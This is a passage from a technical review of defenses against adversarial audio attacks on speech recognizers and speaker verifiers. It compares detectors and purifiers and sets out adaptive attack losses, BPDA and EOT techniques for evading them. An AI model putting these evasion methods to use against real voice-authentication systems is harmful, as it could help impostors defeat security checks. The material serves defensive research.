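The first two premises therefore hold fairly well beyond DeepSpeech, as long as the attacker targets a specific sentence and doesn't try to evade the detector. Among the targeted attacks, AUC was lowest on the Italian recognizer, which also made the most mistakes on ordinary speech. When the ordinary recordings contained background noise, the average AUC for the Carlini-Wagner attack fell slightly, to 0.933.

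Untargeted attacks were much harder to detect. Pizarro and colleagues chose thresholds at which the detector caught at least half of the attacked clips in a validation set and, where possible, raised false alarms on at most 1 percent of ordinary clips. For the three untargeted attacks, the detector flagged an average of 52 percent of ordinary clips, which would make it useless in practice.

Kenansville was easier to detect here than on Google's service, perhaps because Pizarro and colleagues used a strong version of it. On two of the recognizers, in a typical short stretch of audio, its changes had more energy than the speech. The genetic attack was the hardest to detect, probably because it changed only 18 to 44 percent of the words and left few places where the two transcripts could disagree.

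### Comparing two separate halves

The original detector never transcribes the end of a clip on its own. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a variant that does, as an exercise for readers, and report no test of it. It transcribes the left half $x_l$ and the right half $x_r$ separately, joins the two texts and checks whether

$$f(x)=f(x_l)\,\Vert\,f(x_r)$$

where $\Vert$ means joining one text to the other. The failed concatenation attack gives some reason for hope, because perturbations that worked on separate halves stopped working once the halves were joined. But that attack never optimized the joined clip. An adaptive attacker would add a third loss and lower all three together:

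$$\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big)+\ell\big(f(x'_l),\,t_l\big)+\ell\big(f(x'_r),\,t_r\big)$$

Here $t_l$ and $t_r$ are the two parts of the target sentence. The extra condition might make the perturbation louder, but the variant could raise more false alarms. A cut through "kitchen", for example, leaves a fragment on each side, and the recognizer may write two wrong words where the full transcript has one correct word. Cutting at a pause would avoid this, but it would make it easier for the attacker to predict where the cut will be.

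## Detectors based on model disagreement, uncertainty and learned classifiers

WaveGuard and the temporal-dependency detector both run one recognizer on an altered copy of the recording. Other detectors leave the recording as it is. They compare transcripts from different recognizers, measure how certain one recognizer is of its output, or train a separate network to spot perturbations. Each approach has its own premise:

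- An attack computed for one recognizer fails on others, so their transcripts of an attacked clip differ.
- A recognizer is less certain about an attacked clip than about ordinary speech, and its output probabilities show this.
- Perturbations share a pattern that a network can learn from examples.

To stop an adaptive attacker, these signs must also be hard to avoid without making the perturbation much louder.

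### Comparing different recognizers

Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, borrowed an idea from software engineering. For critical systems such as flight control, several teams sometimes write the same program independently and run the versions side by side, because different teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. The detector, MVP-EARS, does this with speech recognizers:

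1. The recognizer that needs protection and one or more others transcribe the recording.
2. A phonetic encoding replaces each word with a code for its pronunciation, so that "their" and "there" count as the same word.
3. The detector compares the protected recognizer's encoded transcript with each of the others. The score runs from 0 for very different texts to 1 for very similar ones.
4. A small classifier decides from these scores whether the clip is adversarial.

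The protected recognizer was DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and the others were DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. In one example, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't" and the attack made DeepSpeech 0.1.0 output "a sight for sore eyes". Google and Amazon both transcribed the original words. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 output "I wish you live", even though it has the same architecture as the attacked version.

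The test used 2,400 ordinary clips and 2,400 attacked clips. Three-quarters of the attacked clips came from the Carlini-Wagner attack and the rest from Taori and colleagues' genetic method. With all three extra recognizers, MVP-EARS classified 99.88 percent of the clips correctly, with one false alarm and five missed attacks. With only DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as the extra recognizer, it reached 99.56 percent. Accuracy fell below 80 percent when the extra recognizer was Kaldi, which made too many mistakes on ordinary speech.

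When Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on one of the two attacks and tested it on the other, it still caught at least 99 percent of the clips. A threshold set using only ordinary speech, to keep false alarms below 5 percent, caught at least 99.8 percent of the attacks. But none of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. Zeng and colleagues also expect it to fail when the attacker's command closely resembles what the speaker said, a weakness it shares with WaveGuard.

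### Fooling several recognizers at once

In 2018 there was no systematic way to make audio that fooled several different recognizers. Zeng and colleagues attacked one recognizer, then used the resulting clip as the starting point for an attack on another. Clips made by attacking Kaldi and then DeepSpeech fooled only DeepSpeech, and clips made by attacking the two versions of DeepSpeech in turn never fooled both.

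These failures are weak evidence, because nothing in the later attack preserves the result of the earlier one. An adaptive attacker would lower the losses of all the recognizers together:

$$\text{minimize }\ \sum_m c_m\,\ell_m(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss of recognizer $m$ for the target sentence $t$, and $c_m$ is its weight. Both versions of DeepSpeech are public, so an attacker could compute their exact gradients. A loud enough perturbation would succeed, as it would against any usable defense. Zeng and colleagues did not run this attack, so their tests do not show how much extra distortion it needs. Google and Amazon keep their models secret, so an attacker would need black-box methods against them.

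Zeng and colleagues simulated the similarity scores of such clips rather than making the clips themselves. To represent a clip that also fools Google's recognizer, they combined the Google score from an ordinary clip with the other scores from attacked clips. A detector trained on real attacks caught only 30 to 65 percent of simulated attacks that fooled all but one recognizer. After training on simulated attacks of this kind, it reached 97.2 percent accuracy, with false alarms on 3.5 percent of ordinary clips. The simulation doesn't measure how hard such audio is to make. If an attack fools every recognizer, all the transcripts agree, so the detector has no disagreement to detect.

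### Transcribing with parts of the network switched off

A detector can also get differing transcripts from a single recognizer by disturbing the network. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin, 2020) does this with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's neurons. Developers normally use dropout only in training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one neuron.

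The detector transcribes each clip 50 times with dropout on. It picks the medoid, the transcript with the smallest average edit distance to the others, and measures each transcript's distance from it. Suppose four passes give "open the door" twice, "open a door" once and "open the floor" once. The medoid is "open the door", and the distances are 0, 0, 3 and 2. Attacked clips usually produce larger distances. A classifier uses four statistics of the distance distribution to decide whether a clip was attacked.

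On DeepSpeech, with a tenth of the neurons off, the detector classified 96.5 percent of clips correctly in the test with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 92 percent with Qin and colleagues' hidden attack. Jayashankar and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which adds a second loss computed with dropout on:

$$\ell(x+\delta,\,t)+\beta\,\ell_{\text{drop}}(x+\delta,\,t)$$

This lowered accuracy to 88.5 percent, even though they had trained the classifier on clips from this very attack.

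A better attack would probably evade the detector more often. The attack used a dropout rate of 5 percent, while the detector used 10 percent. At 10 percent, the attack almost never produced the target sentence, which Jayashankar and colleagues took as evidence that the defense is strong. But working perturbations must exist at that rate too if they are allowed to be loud enough, so the search failed to find them. Jayashankar and colleagues do not mention using EOT to average the gradient over several dropout draws. They also do not report how loud the adaptive perturbations were, so it is unknown how loud a perturbation must be to evade the detector.

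### Adding noise to the recognizer's output

Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, measure uncertainty with much less computation. DeepSpeech gives every letter a raw score, called a logit, in each frame before it computes probabilities. In a sample of 50 ordinary and 50 attacked clips, the gap between the two highest logits was mostly around 4 to 6 for attacked clips but often larger, up to about 10, for ordinary clips. They suspect the original speech, still present in the attacked audio, keeps the logits of the original letters high.

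Their detector adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every logit, decodes the text again and compares it with the original transcript. It averages the character error rate over four noise draws and flags the clip if the result is above 60 percent. If two logits differ by $g$, the noise reverses their order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{3\sqrt2}\right)$$

which is 12 percent for a gap of 5 but only 0.9 percent for a gap of 10. Noise therefore garbles an attacked transcript much more than an ordinary one. The network runs only once per clip, and only the decoding has to be repeated.

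The detector made no errors on 500 Carlini-Wagner clips, 500 clips from Taori and colleagues' attack, and the matching ordinary clips. Its advantage over other detectors was larger for attacks played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a phone half a meter away. The table shows the share of 500 such clips that each detector missed. The attack was designed to survive room echoes, and none of the detectors was part of its optimization:

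| Detector | Missed attacks |
|---|---|
| Comparing transcripts before and after filtering | 98.6% |
| Temporal dependency, cut at 1/2 | 58.8% |
| Temporal dependency, cut at 4/5 | 61.2% |
| Comparing transcripts after adding simulated echoes | 10.6% |
| Logit noising | 1.4% |

Perturbations robust enough to survive playback in a real room often survived filtering and cutting too, so an attacker can evade a detector that relies on perturbations being fragile without knowing the detector exists. Logit noising had an advantage in this comparison because Park, Ji and Kim had tuned it on other clips from the same attack. It caught 15 of 16 clips from Metamorph, another loudspeaker attack, without that advantage.

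They left adaptive attacks to future work and predicted that these would take too much computation. But the logits come from the differentiable part of the recognizer, so an attacker can demand a larger gap by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_i\max\Big(0,\;m-\big(z_{i,\pi_i}-\max_{k\ne\pi_i}z_{i,k}\big)\Big)$$

Here $z_{i,k}$ is the logit of letter $k$ in frame $i$, $\pi_i$ is the letter the attacker wants in that frame, and $m$ is a gap typical of ordinary speech. The penalty would keep the Carlini-Wagner attack from shrinking the perturbation until only small gaps are left, but the resulting audio would be noisier.

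### Output probabilities in DistriBlock

Pizarro and colleagues used the output probabilities themselves in DistriBlock, and unlike the developers of logit noising, they tested an adaptive attack. At every step, DistriBlock computes six numbers from the probabilities of all the tokens (letters, characters or word pieces) in the recognizer's vocabulary: their maximum, minimum and median, two measures of how much they have changed by the next step, and the entropy

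$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

If a recognizer assigns four tokens the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and the median is 0.01. If it assigns them 0.55, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.0 and the median is 0.2. The recognizer picks the same token in both cases but is much less certain in the second.

DistriBlock takes the mean, median, maximum and minimum of each of the six numbers over the whole clip, which gives 24 possible scores. The simplest version fits a bell curve to one score on ordinary clips and flags any clip whose score is too unlikely under that curve, so it needs no attacked clips. Another version feeds the scores to a small neural network, which Pizarro and colleagues trained on 80 ordinary and 80 Carlini-Wagner clips. Either version takes about 20 milliseconds per clip.

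The mean of the median probability worked best overall, although Pizarro and colleagues could not explain why. Mean entropy, which Däubener and colleagues had used in 2020 to detect attacks on digit recognizers, was about as good. The table shows the average AUC over the same seven recognizers as in the tests of temporal dependency, with noise flooding for comparison:

| Attack | Noise flooding | Bell curve | Small network |
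|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.896 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Carlini-Wagner, against noisy ordinary speech | 0.948 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Psychoacoustic hiding | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| PGD | 0.796 | 0.866 | 0.796 |
| Kenansville | 0.816 | 0.898 | 0.919 |
| Genetic | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.694 |

The premise about uncertainty therefore holds well for targeted attacks, including those on wav2vec 2.0 and transformer recognizers, but less well for untargeted ones. With thresholds meant to catch at least half of the attacks, the bell-curve version flagged 49 percent of ordinary clips in the untargeted tests, and the network flagged 15 percent. The network had trained only on Carlini-Wagner clips and did no better than guessing against PGD on two of the recognizers.

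### How much louder an attack on DistriBlock has to be

For the adaptive attack, Pizarro and colleagues added the detector's score to the usual attack loss $\ell_{\text{attack}}$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(x+\delta)+\alpha\,\big|\bar s-s(x+\delta)\big|$$

The constant $\bar s$ is the average score of ordinary clips, and $\alpha$ was 0.3. The attack started from finished Carlini-Wagner clips and ran for 1,000 steps, lowering the distortion limit only in the second half. It still produced the target sentence almost every time. The detector's accuracy fell to 45 percent with the bell curve and 54 percent with the network, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

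Evading the detector took a much louder perturbation. Averaged over the seven recognizers, the perturbation's relative loudness rose from −43 to −13 dB, about a 30-fold increase in peak amplitude. The average segmental SNR fell from 22 to −1.5 dB, so the noise typically had more energy than the speech. In other settings the perturbation was quieter, but the detector caught more of the adversarial examples. Pizarro and colleagues conclude that an adaptive attack is either detectable or very noisy.

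Their additional tests include exceptions. In one setting, the attack gradually put more weight on the detector's score. On an English recognizer, it lowered the AUC to 0.53 at a loudness of −24 dB, which is 10 dB quieter than the main adaptive attack and only 9 dB louder than an attack on the undefended recognizer. On an Italian recognizer, the AUC fell to 0.47 at −27 dB, 17 dB louder than without the detector. On the other five recognizers, the AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.98.

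Even these figures may overstate how much louder attacks must be to evade DistriBlock, because the loss pulls every clip toward the average score of ordinary speech, while the detector accepts a range of scores. DistriBlock clearly forces attacks to be louder, but the required increase varies between recognizers and is probably smaller than 30 dB.

Pizarro and colleagues also propose a backup detector for noisy attacks. It filters the clip, removes noise and compares the transcripts before and after. Its accuracy against the adaptive clips averaged 88 to 97 percent, depending on which version of DistriBlock the attack had targeted, but the attack was not designed to evade the backup. The filtering version of WaveGuard works in a similar way, and evading it took only about 1 dB of extra distortion.

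### Networks trained to recognize attacks

In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* (2019), Samizade, Tan and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell adversarial clips from ordinary ones using only MFCCs, the compact spectral features that DeepSpeech also uses. The network does not use the recognizer's output. It examines small patches, two frames by two coefficients, to pick up faint irregularities.

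They made two collections, each half ordinary and half adversarial. One had 1,800 clips and used the Carlini-Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, while the other had 3,600 and used a genetic attack on spoken commands. The table shows accuracy on clips held out from training:

| Training attacks | Tested on Carlini-Wagner | Tested on genetic |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| Genetic | 48.8% | 98.4% |
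| Both | 95.5% | 96.4% |

The network detected the attack it was trained on almost perfectly, even when the target sentences had lengths not seen in training. It did much worse on the other attack, and after training on clips from the genetic attack, it was no better than guessing on Carlini-Wagner clips. It had apparently learned the traces of one attack method rather than a pattern common to adversarial audio. Training on both attacks helped, but a defender cannot collect examples of attacks that do not exist yet. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) names the need for a separate classifier for each threat as the main drawback of such detectors.

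Samizade and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. Their detector should be easier to attack than WaveGuard, because both the MFCC computation and the network are differentiable. An attacker can add the network's suspicion score to the loss and compute exact gradients without BPDA. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed all ten image detectors they studied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They concluded that the properties these detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

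### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack is nearly as hard as recovering the correct answer if computing time doesn't matter, even though detection seems easier. In the proof, a detector is robust up to a distance $\varepsilon$ on an input if it accepts and correctly labels the original, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within that distance. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$.

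Suppose a detector for spoken commands is robust on a clip of "stop" as long as no sample changes by more than 10, and an attacker changes samples by up to 5. The classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the attacked clip. If the detector accepts the clip, the classifier outputs the detector's label, which must be "stop".
2. If the detector rejects the clip, the classifier searches all clips within 5 of it for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that clip's label.

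The search always succeeds, because the original clip is within 5 of the attacked one and the detector accepts it. The label is always right, because any clip $x'$ that the search finds is close enough to the original $x$. If $\hat x$ is the attacked clip, then

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le 5+5=10$$

and within 10 of the original the detector never accepts a clip with the wrong label. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved a converse, in which a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust up to $\varepsilon$.

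Researchers can use the theorem to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published image detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector's reported robust accuracy of 75 percent implied a classifier with the same accuracy against perturbations half as large, where the best known classifier had 30 percent. The most likely explanation is that the developers had tested their detectors against weak attacks, since most had not tried adaptive ones.

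The same check is useful for audio, where halving a perturbation makes it 6 dB quieter. If a detector stopped every harmful perturbation up to −31 dB, the average loudness of the original Carlini-Wagner attack, it would imply that a recognizer exists that can withstand every attack up to −37 dB. The most robust recognizer in Joshi and colleagues' tests still got a quarter of the words wrong at an even quieter limit of −40 dB. The near-perfect scores of MVP-EARS and logit noising are therefore believable for particular attacks, but not as evidence of robustness to every perturbation up to −31 dB.

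The theorem leaves open the possibility of a fast robust detector without a fast robust classifier. The classifier it describes is too slow to use, since a one-second clip with 16,000 samples has $11^{16{,}000}$ variants within 5 of it. Tramèr doubts that unlimited computing time would make classifiers much more robust, because the robustness of current ones seems to depend more on the amount of training data, but this is not proven.

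The proof also requires a true distance measure, in which going through an intermediate point is never shorter than going directly. The largest change to any audio sample qualifies, but a rule that allows any inaudible change may not. Finally, the theorem counts every accepted wrong transcript as a failure, so it does not cover the easier task of stopping only an attacker's chosen commands while allowing small transcription errors.

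## Defenses of speaker verification

Researchers protect speaker verifiers in much the same ways as speech recognizers, by altering the recording, retraining the model or rejecting suspicious clips. These defenses have four premises:

- A small change to an attacked recording cancels the effect of the perturbation but leaves the voice recognizable.
- A score that an attacker has raised is less stable than the score of the real speaker.
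- An attacker who knows the defense has to use a much louder perturbation.
- An impostor needs a computed perturbation in the first place.

### Enrollment, embeddings and scores

A neural network turns a recording of any length into an embedding, a list of usually a few hundred numbers that describes the voice. When a user enrolls, the system stores the embedding $e$ of that recording. Later it computes the embedding $F(x)$ of a new recording $x$ and measures the angle between the two, usually with the cosine similarity:

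$$s(x)=\frac{\langle F(x),\,e\rangle}{\lVert F(x)\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

The system accepts the speaker if $s(x)$ is at least the threshold $\tau$. Raising the threshold admits fewer impostors but rejects more real users. Researchers often report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the enrolled user's is (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.7. A new recording of the user gives (0.8, 0.6) and a score of 0.96, so the system accepts it. A stranger's recording gives (1, 0) and a score of 0.6, so the system rejects it. An attacker who turns the stranger's embedding 8 degrees toward the user's raises the score to just above 0.7, so the system accepts the recording, although its embedding is still much closer to the stranger's original embedding than to the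 user's.

An attacker can fool a speaker verifier by pushing a single score past a threshold, using a recording that contains any words, whereas making a speech recognizer output a chosen sentence requires getting every word right and in order. A black-box attacker who can see the score can also use it to check whether each attempt came closer. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some cloud services return such scores even when the user sees only "accept" or "reject".

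The defender also gains some freedom, because a defense can reorder the sounds or make words hard to understand as long as the voice stays recognizable.

### Twenty-two transformations against seven attacks

The 2022 study by Chen and colleagues is the broadest test of defenses for speaker recognition systems. They tested speaker identification, in which the system picks one person from a group, and counted an attack as successful if the system picked any wrong person. They expect similar results for verification.

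Of the 22 transformations, four change the samples directly (rounding, added noise, and average and median smoothing), three remove high or low frequencies, seven are codecs, and eight are versions of a new method called feature compression.

The four white-box attacks were the single-step FGSM, PGD, and two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The other three were black-box. FAKEBOB estimates gradients from the scores, SirenAttack moves a swarm of candidate perturbations toward the best ones found so far, and Kenansville removes faint parts of the speech.

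The first target was an older statistical model from the Kaldi toolkit, with ten enrolled speakers and 1,000 test recordings. The table shows the model's accuracy under oblivious attacks. One Carlini-Wagner attack stopped as soon as the model picked the wrong person, while the other continued until the model was confident in the wrong answer. The average SNRs are those of the perturbations:

| Transformation | No attack | Carlini-Wagner, early stop (53 dB) | Carlini-Wagner, confident (30 dB) | PGD, 100 steps (31 dB) |
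|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Added noise | 89.2% | 89.1% | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| Rounding | 86.8% | 86.8% | 49.9% | 67.2% |
| Feature compression | 94.0% | 91.4% | 42.0% | 20.8% |
| Opus | 88.6% | 84.0% | 31.5% | 23.3% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4% | 87.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 87.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average smoothing | 98.1% | 96.8% | 0% | 0% |

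Every transformation seemed to work against the attack that stopped early. Smoothing and MP3 compression gave no protection against attacks that kept going, even though the attacker didn't know about these transformations. The first premise therefore holds mainly for perturbations that barely succeed. The black-box attacks also stop early or search less thoroughly, which explains why most transformations did well against them.

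In the adaptive tests, Chen and colleagues backpropagated through the differentiable operations, used BPDA with the identity function for rounding and codecs, and averaged gradients over random draws (EOT) for the randomized methods. Most of the transformations became ineffective. Adding noise, which had worked best in the oblivious tests, no longer stopped white-box attackers.

SirenAttack at first seemed unable to get past smoothing and filtering, even when adapted to them, because its distortion limit was too low. With a limit ten times as high, the adaptive attack cut accuracy to zero against average smoothing and downsampling, and to 42 percent against the low-pass filter.

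### Constant and variable bit rates

A codec with a constant bit rate uses the same number of bits for every second of audio, while one with a variable bit rate uses more for complex passages and fewer for simple ones. Chen and colleagues tested MP3 and AAC at both constant and variable bit rates, and Opus, Speex and AMR at constant bit rates.

BPDA with the identity function worked well against variable-rate codecs. It cut accuracy under the early-stopping Carlini-Wagner attack from almost 90 percent to about 20 percent for AAC and 28 percent for MP3, with perturbations at most about 4 dB louder. Against constant-rate MP3 and AAC, the same attack needed perturbations 18 to 20 dB louder. Adaptive PGD did no better against constant-rate codecs than PGD that did not account for them.

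The identity function is a poor approximation of constant-rate codecs because these codecs change the audio much more than rounding or variable-rate codecs do. Chen and colleagues measured the change as the distance between recordings before and after each operation.

Codecs can also shift the audio slightly in time. If a codec delays the audio by 20 samples, the gradient for output sample 1,000 should be applied to input sample 980, but the straight-through estimator applies it to input sample 1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest aligning the two signals first or using a better approximation of the codec, but they did not test either idea.

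Whether a codec uses a constant or variable bit rate may matter less than how strongly it compresses the audio. Chen and colleagues ran the constant-rate codecs at only 6.6 to 24 kbps because those settings worked best against FGSM. The variable-rate versions barely lowered accuracy on ordinary speech, so they probably removed much less detail. A constant-rate codec at a high bit rate might be as easy to attack as the variable-rate ones.

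An attacker may not need BPDA against constant-rate codecs. Ordinary PGD cut accuracy to zero with constant-rate MP3 at an SNR of 31 dB, and to between 16 and 23 percent with Opus, Speex and AMR. It is still unknown how quiet a well-designed attack on these codecs could be.

Variable bit rates did better against black-box attacks. Chen and colleagues suspect that the changing rate causes the scores to jump, making FAKEBOB's gradient estimates unreliable. A white-box attacker can avoid this problem, so variable bit rates offer protection only while the model stays secret.

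### Feature compression by clustering

Most speaker models start by turning the audio into a table with one row of spectral features for each short frame, about 100 rows per second. Chen and colleagues' feature compression (FeCo) replaces similar rows with their average:

1. Choose the number of groups as a share of the number of rows. With a share of 0.2, a one-second clip with 100 rows gets 20 groups.
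2. Pick that many rows at random as starting centers.
3. Assign every row to the nearest center, replace each center with the average of its group, and repeat.
4. Pass only the final averages to the rest of the speaker model.

Suppose six rows contain one number each: 10, 11, 12, 30, 31 and 32. Splitting them into two groups of similar values gives averages of 11 and 31. If a perturbation raises the 12 to 15, the first average rises from 11 to 12, so two-thirds of the change disappears. Grouping rows from different moments would ruin a transcript, but it does less harm to a description of the voice.

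The eight versions came from applying each of two clustering methods at four points in the feature computation. One method was ordinary clustering, and the other kept the rows in their original order. Ordinary clustering of the first features computed from the audio worked best overall.

Because the clustering starts from random centers, the same clip can produce different averages each time. Chen and colleagues tried two ways around this. In the replicate attack, they took a clip that fooled the undefended model and repeated each of its rows about five times, hoping that the clustering would merge the copies and return the original rows. The clustering returned almost the same rows but in a different order, and turning the repeated rows back into sound added noise. The second attack, EOT, fooled the model more often, and its changes were less audible.

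### Feature compression with adversarial training

Feature compression alone did not stop white-box attackers, so Chen and colleagues combined it with adversarial training on 10-step PGD. They used AudioNet, a small convolutional network, to identify 251 speakers. The attacks accounted for each transformation and could change a sample by at most 0.002 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1.

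| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 95.67% | 58.19% | 53.83% |
| Adversarial, with average smoothing | 93.59% | 53.83% | 43.12% |
| Adversarial, with downsampling | 95.32% | 51.44% | 44.06% |
| Adversarial, with added noise | 95.57% | 61.10% | 59.22% |
| Adversarial, with rounding | 95.74% | 72.12% | 64.08% |
| Adversarial, with feature compression | 97.81% | 93.65% | 85.50% |

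Smoothing and downsampling made adversarial training less effective. Feature compression raised accuracy under the 100-step attack by almost 32 percentage points and also improved accuracy on ordinary speech. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the random clustering, which gave the model more varied training data.

Much of that gain disappeared when they improved the attack. On 1,000 of the test clips, they averaged each gradient over 275 random draws instead of 50 and took smaller steps, which reduced accuracy to 60.62 percent. The model with adversarial training alone fell to 47.0 percent when they tuned its attack, so the combined defense was still 13.62 points better. Attacking the combined defense took 27,500 passes through the model for each clip, compared with 100 for adversarial training alone, but the extra computing time would hardly deter someone trying to get into a bank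 account.

The combined defense did even better under a Carlini-Wagner attack with no distortion limit, keeping 96.0 percent accuracy while adversarial training alone kept none, but this result is less believable. An attack without a limit should always succeed, so the search must have gone wrong. It probably stopped as soon as a perturbation barely worked, and a fresh clustering then undid the effect. When Chen and colleagues made the attack continue until the model gave the wrong answer with high confidence, it succeeded nearly every time.

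Those successful perturbations had an average SNR of 15.6 dB, compared with 37 dB against adversarial training alone. Their amplitude was about twelve times greater, so the combination seems to make attacks considerably louder. But an attacker may not need perturbations this loud, because the attack did not search for the quietest one that works reliably.

The gradient may also have a weakness that averaging can't fix. It measures how changing a row moves the average of its current group, but not whether a larger change could move the row into another group. A smooth version of the assignment, like the one Prescott and colleagues used for neural codecs, might work better. Nobody else appears to have published an attack on feature compression, so the evidence for its remaining advantage comes from one team's tests of an older network.

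### Purifiers for speaker verifiers

Purifiers for speaker systems have developed in the same order as those for speech. Researchers first tried filters and added noise, then self-supervised models, which learn from unlabeled speech, and more recently neural codecs and diffusion models. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several of these purifiers on ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verifier, but left out the self-supervised one.

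The undefended verifier had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.25 percent on 4,000 ordinary comparisons. A 50-step gradient attack with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB raised the EER to 69.35 percent. An EER above 50 percent means strangers usually scored higher than the real speakers.

AudioPure lowered the EER under this oblivious attack to 3.85 percent, and nearly all of that protection came from the noise it adds before denoising. When Bai and colleagues kept the added noise but left out the denoising, the EER was 4.05 percent. DAP, an earlier diffusion purifier for speaker verification that removes noise without first adding any, had an EER of 28.15 percent.

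Bai and colleagues concluded that a purifier should learn what noise to add. Their method, PnP, uses a small network to predict noise for each recording and mixes the predicted noise with random noise. They trained the network on attacked clips to keep the embedding close to that of the clean recording. The main version, PnP-Diff, takes about 1.4 percent of a recording's duration to run, including verification.

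For the adaptive test, they computed gradients through the purifier and the verifier together:

| Defense | EER, no attack | EER, oblivious attack | EER, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | n/a |
| Plain noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP, learned noise added directly | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
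| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain noise and AudioPure did equally well against the oblivious attack, but AudioPure did much better against the adaptive one. Whether AudioPure is really that much more robust is unclear. With one step, it adds about as much noise as the plain version, and its denoising removed hardly any of it. The ratio of speech to distortion in the attacked clips was 12.5 dB after AudioPure and 12.4 dB after plain noise. Denoising that changes the audio so little may have protected the verifier mainly by giving the attacker a poor gradient.

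The result for plain noise is also strange. The same clips produced an EER of 41.60 percent with the noise but only 2.40 percent without it, although a perturbation that works for many random draws of noise should usually work without noise too. The attack may have fitted particular draws that the test then reused, which would make plain noise look like a weaker defense than it is.

Bai and colleagues do not mention averaging over random draws, so the adaptive error rates of about 10 percent for AudioPure and PnP-Diff are probably too low. Even as reported, these rates are several times the verifier's normal error rate.

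The EER can also hide what would happen in practice, because researchers compute it with a new threshold chosen for the attacked recordings, while a working verifier keeps the threshold it had before the attack. Bai and colleagues used a fixed threshold only for FAKEBOB, whose success rate fell from 76.6 percent to between 2.4 and 6.4 percent, depending on the defense.

### Detectors that compare scores

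A speaker system can also compare the score of a recording before and after a change $g$, and reject the recording when

$$\big|s(x)-s(g(x))\big|>\theta$$

The vocoder detector mentioned earlier works this way, changing the audio by resynthesizing it. *LMD* (2022) hides parts of the spectrum that a network learns to select. A newer detector, MDD, hides parts of the mel spectrogram and fills them in with a diffusion model.

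These methods do well against oblivious attacks. With a threshold that rejected 1 percent of ordinary clips, MDD caught 94.1 percent of clips from a 50-step PGD attack. When Bai and colleagues used purifiers as detectors against the same kind of attack, PnP-Diff caught 96.6 percent and plain noise caught 94.55 percent. Adding noise therefore worked about as well as elaborately reconstructing the speech.

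They did not run an adaptive attack on these detectors. An adaptive attacker would try to raise both scores together, as in the joint attack on WaveGuard. This should be easier here, because pushing two scores above a threshold is less demanding than producing two identical transcripts.

Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that two other detectors also had not been tested against adaptive attacks. One was a network trained to recognize attacked clips, and the other compared the outputs of two different speaker models.

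### FraudWhistler

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FraudWhistler*, did test adaptive attacks, and used them to choose the parts of their detector. They tried 15 ways of distorting a recording and measured how much each one lowered the speaker score. If a distortion lowers the score of attacked clips by 0.7 and of ordinary clips by 0.1, the gap is 0.6, and a larger gap makes attacks easier to detect. The adaptive attacker used PGD to make the recording pass as the target speaker both before and after the distortion. The table shows the gap for 11 of the 15:

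| Distortion | Gap, oblivious attack | Gap, adaptive attack | Used in the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.68 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Codec | 0.64 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Rounding | 0.61 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Added echoes | 0.47 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Deleting some frequencies | 0.39 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Deleting short pieces | 0.38 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 | No |
| Resampling | 0.34 | −0.09 | No |
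| Changing the speed | 0.34 | −0.18 | No |
| Griffin-Lim resynthesis | 0.40 | 0.48 | No, too slow |
| LPC resynthesis | 0.17 | 0.16 | No, too slow |

A negative gap means the attacked clips were more stable than ordinary ones. The second premise therefore failed completely for smoothing, resampling and speed changes once the attacker prepared for them.

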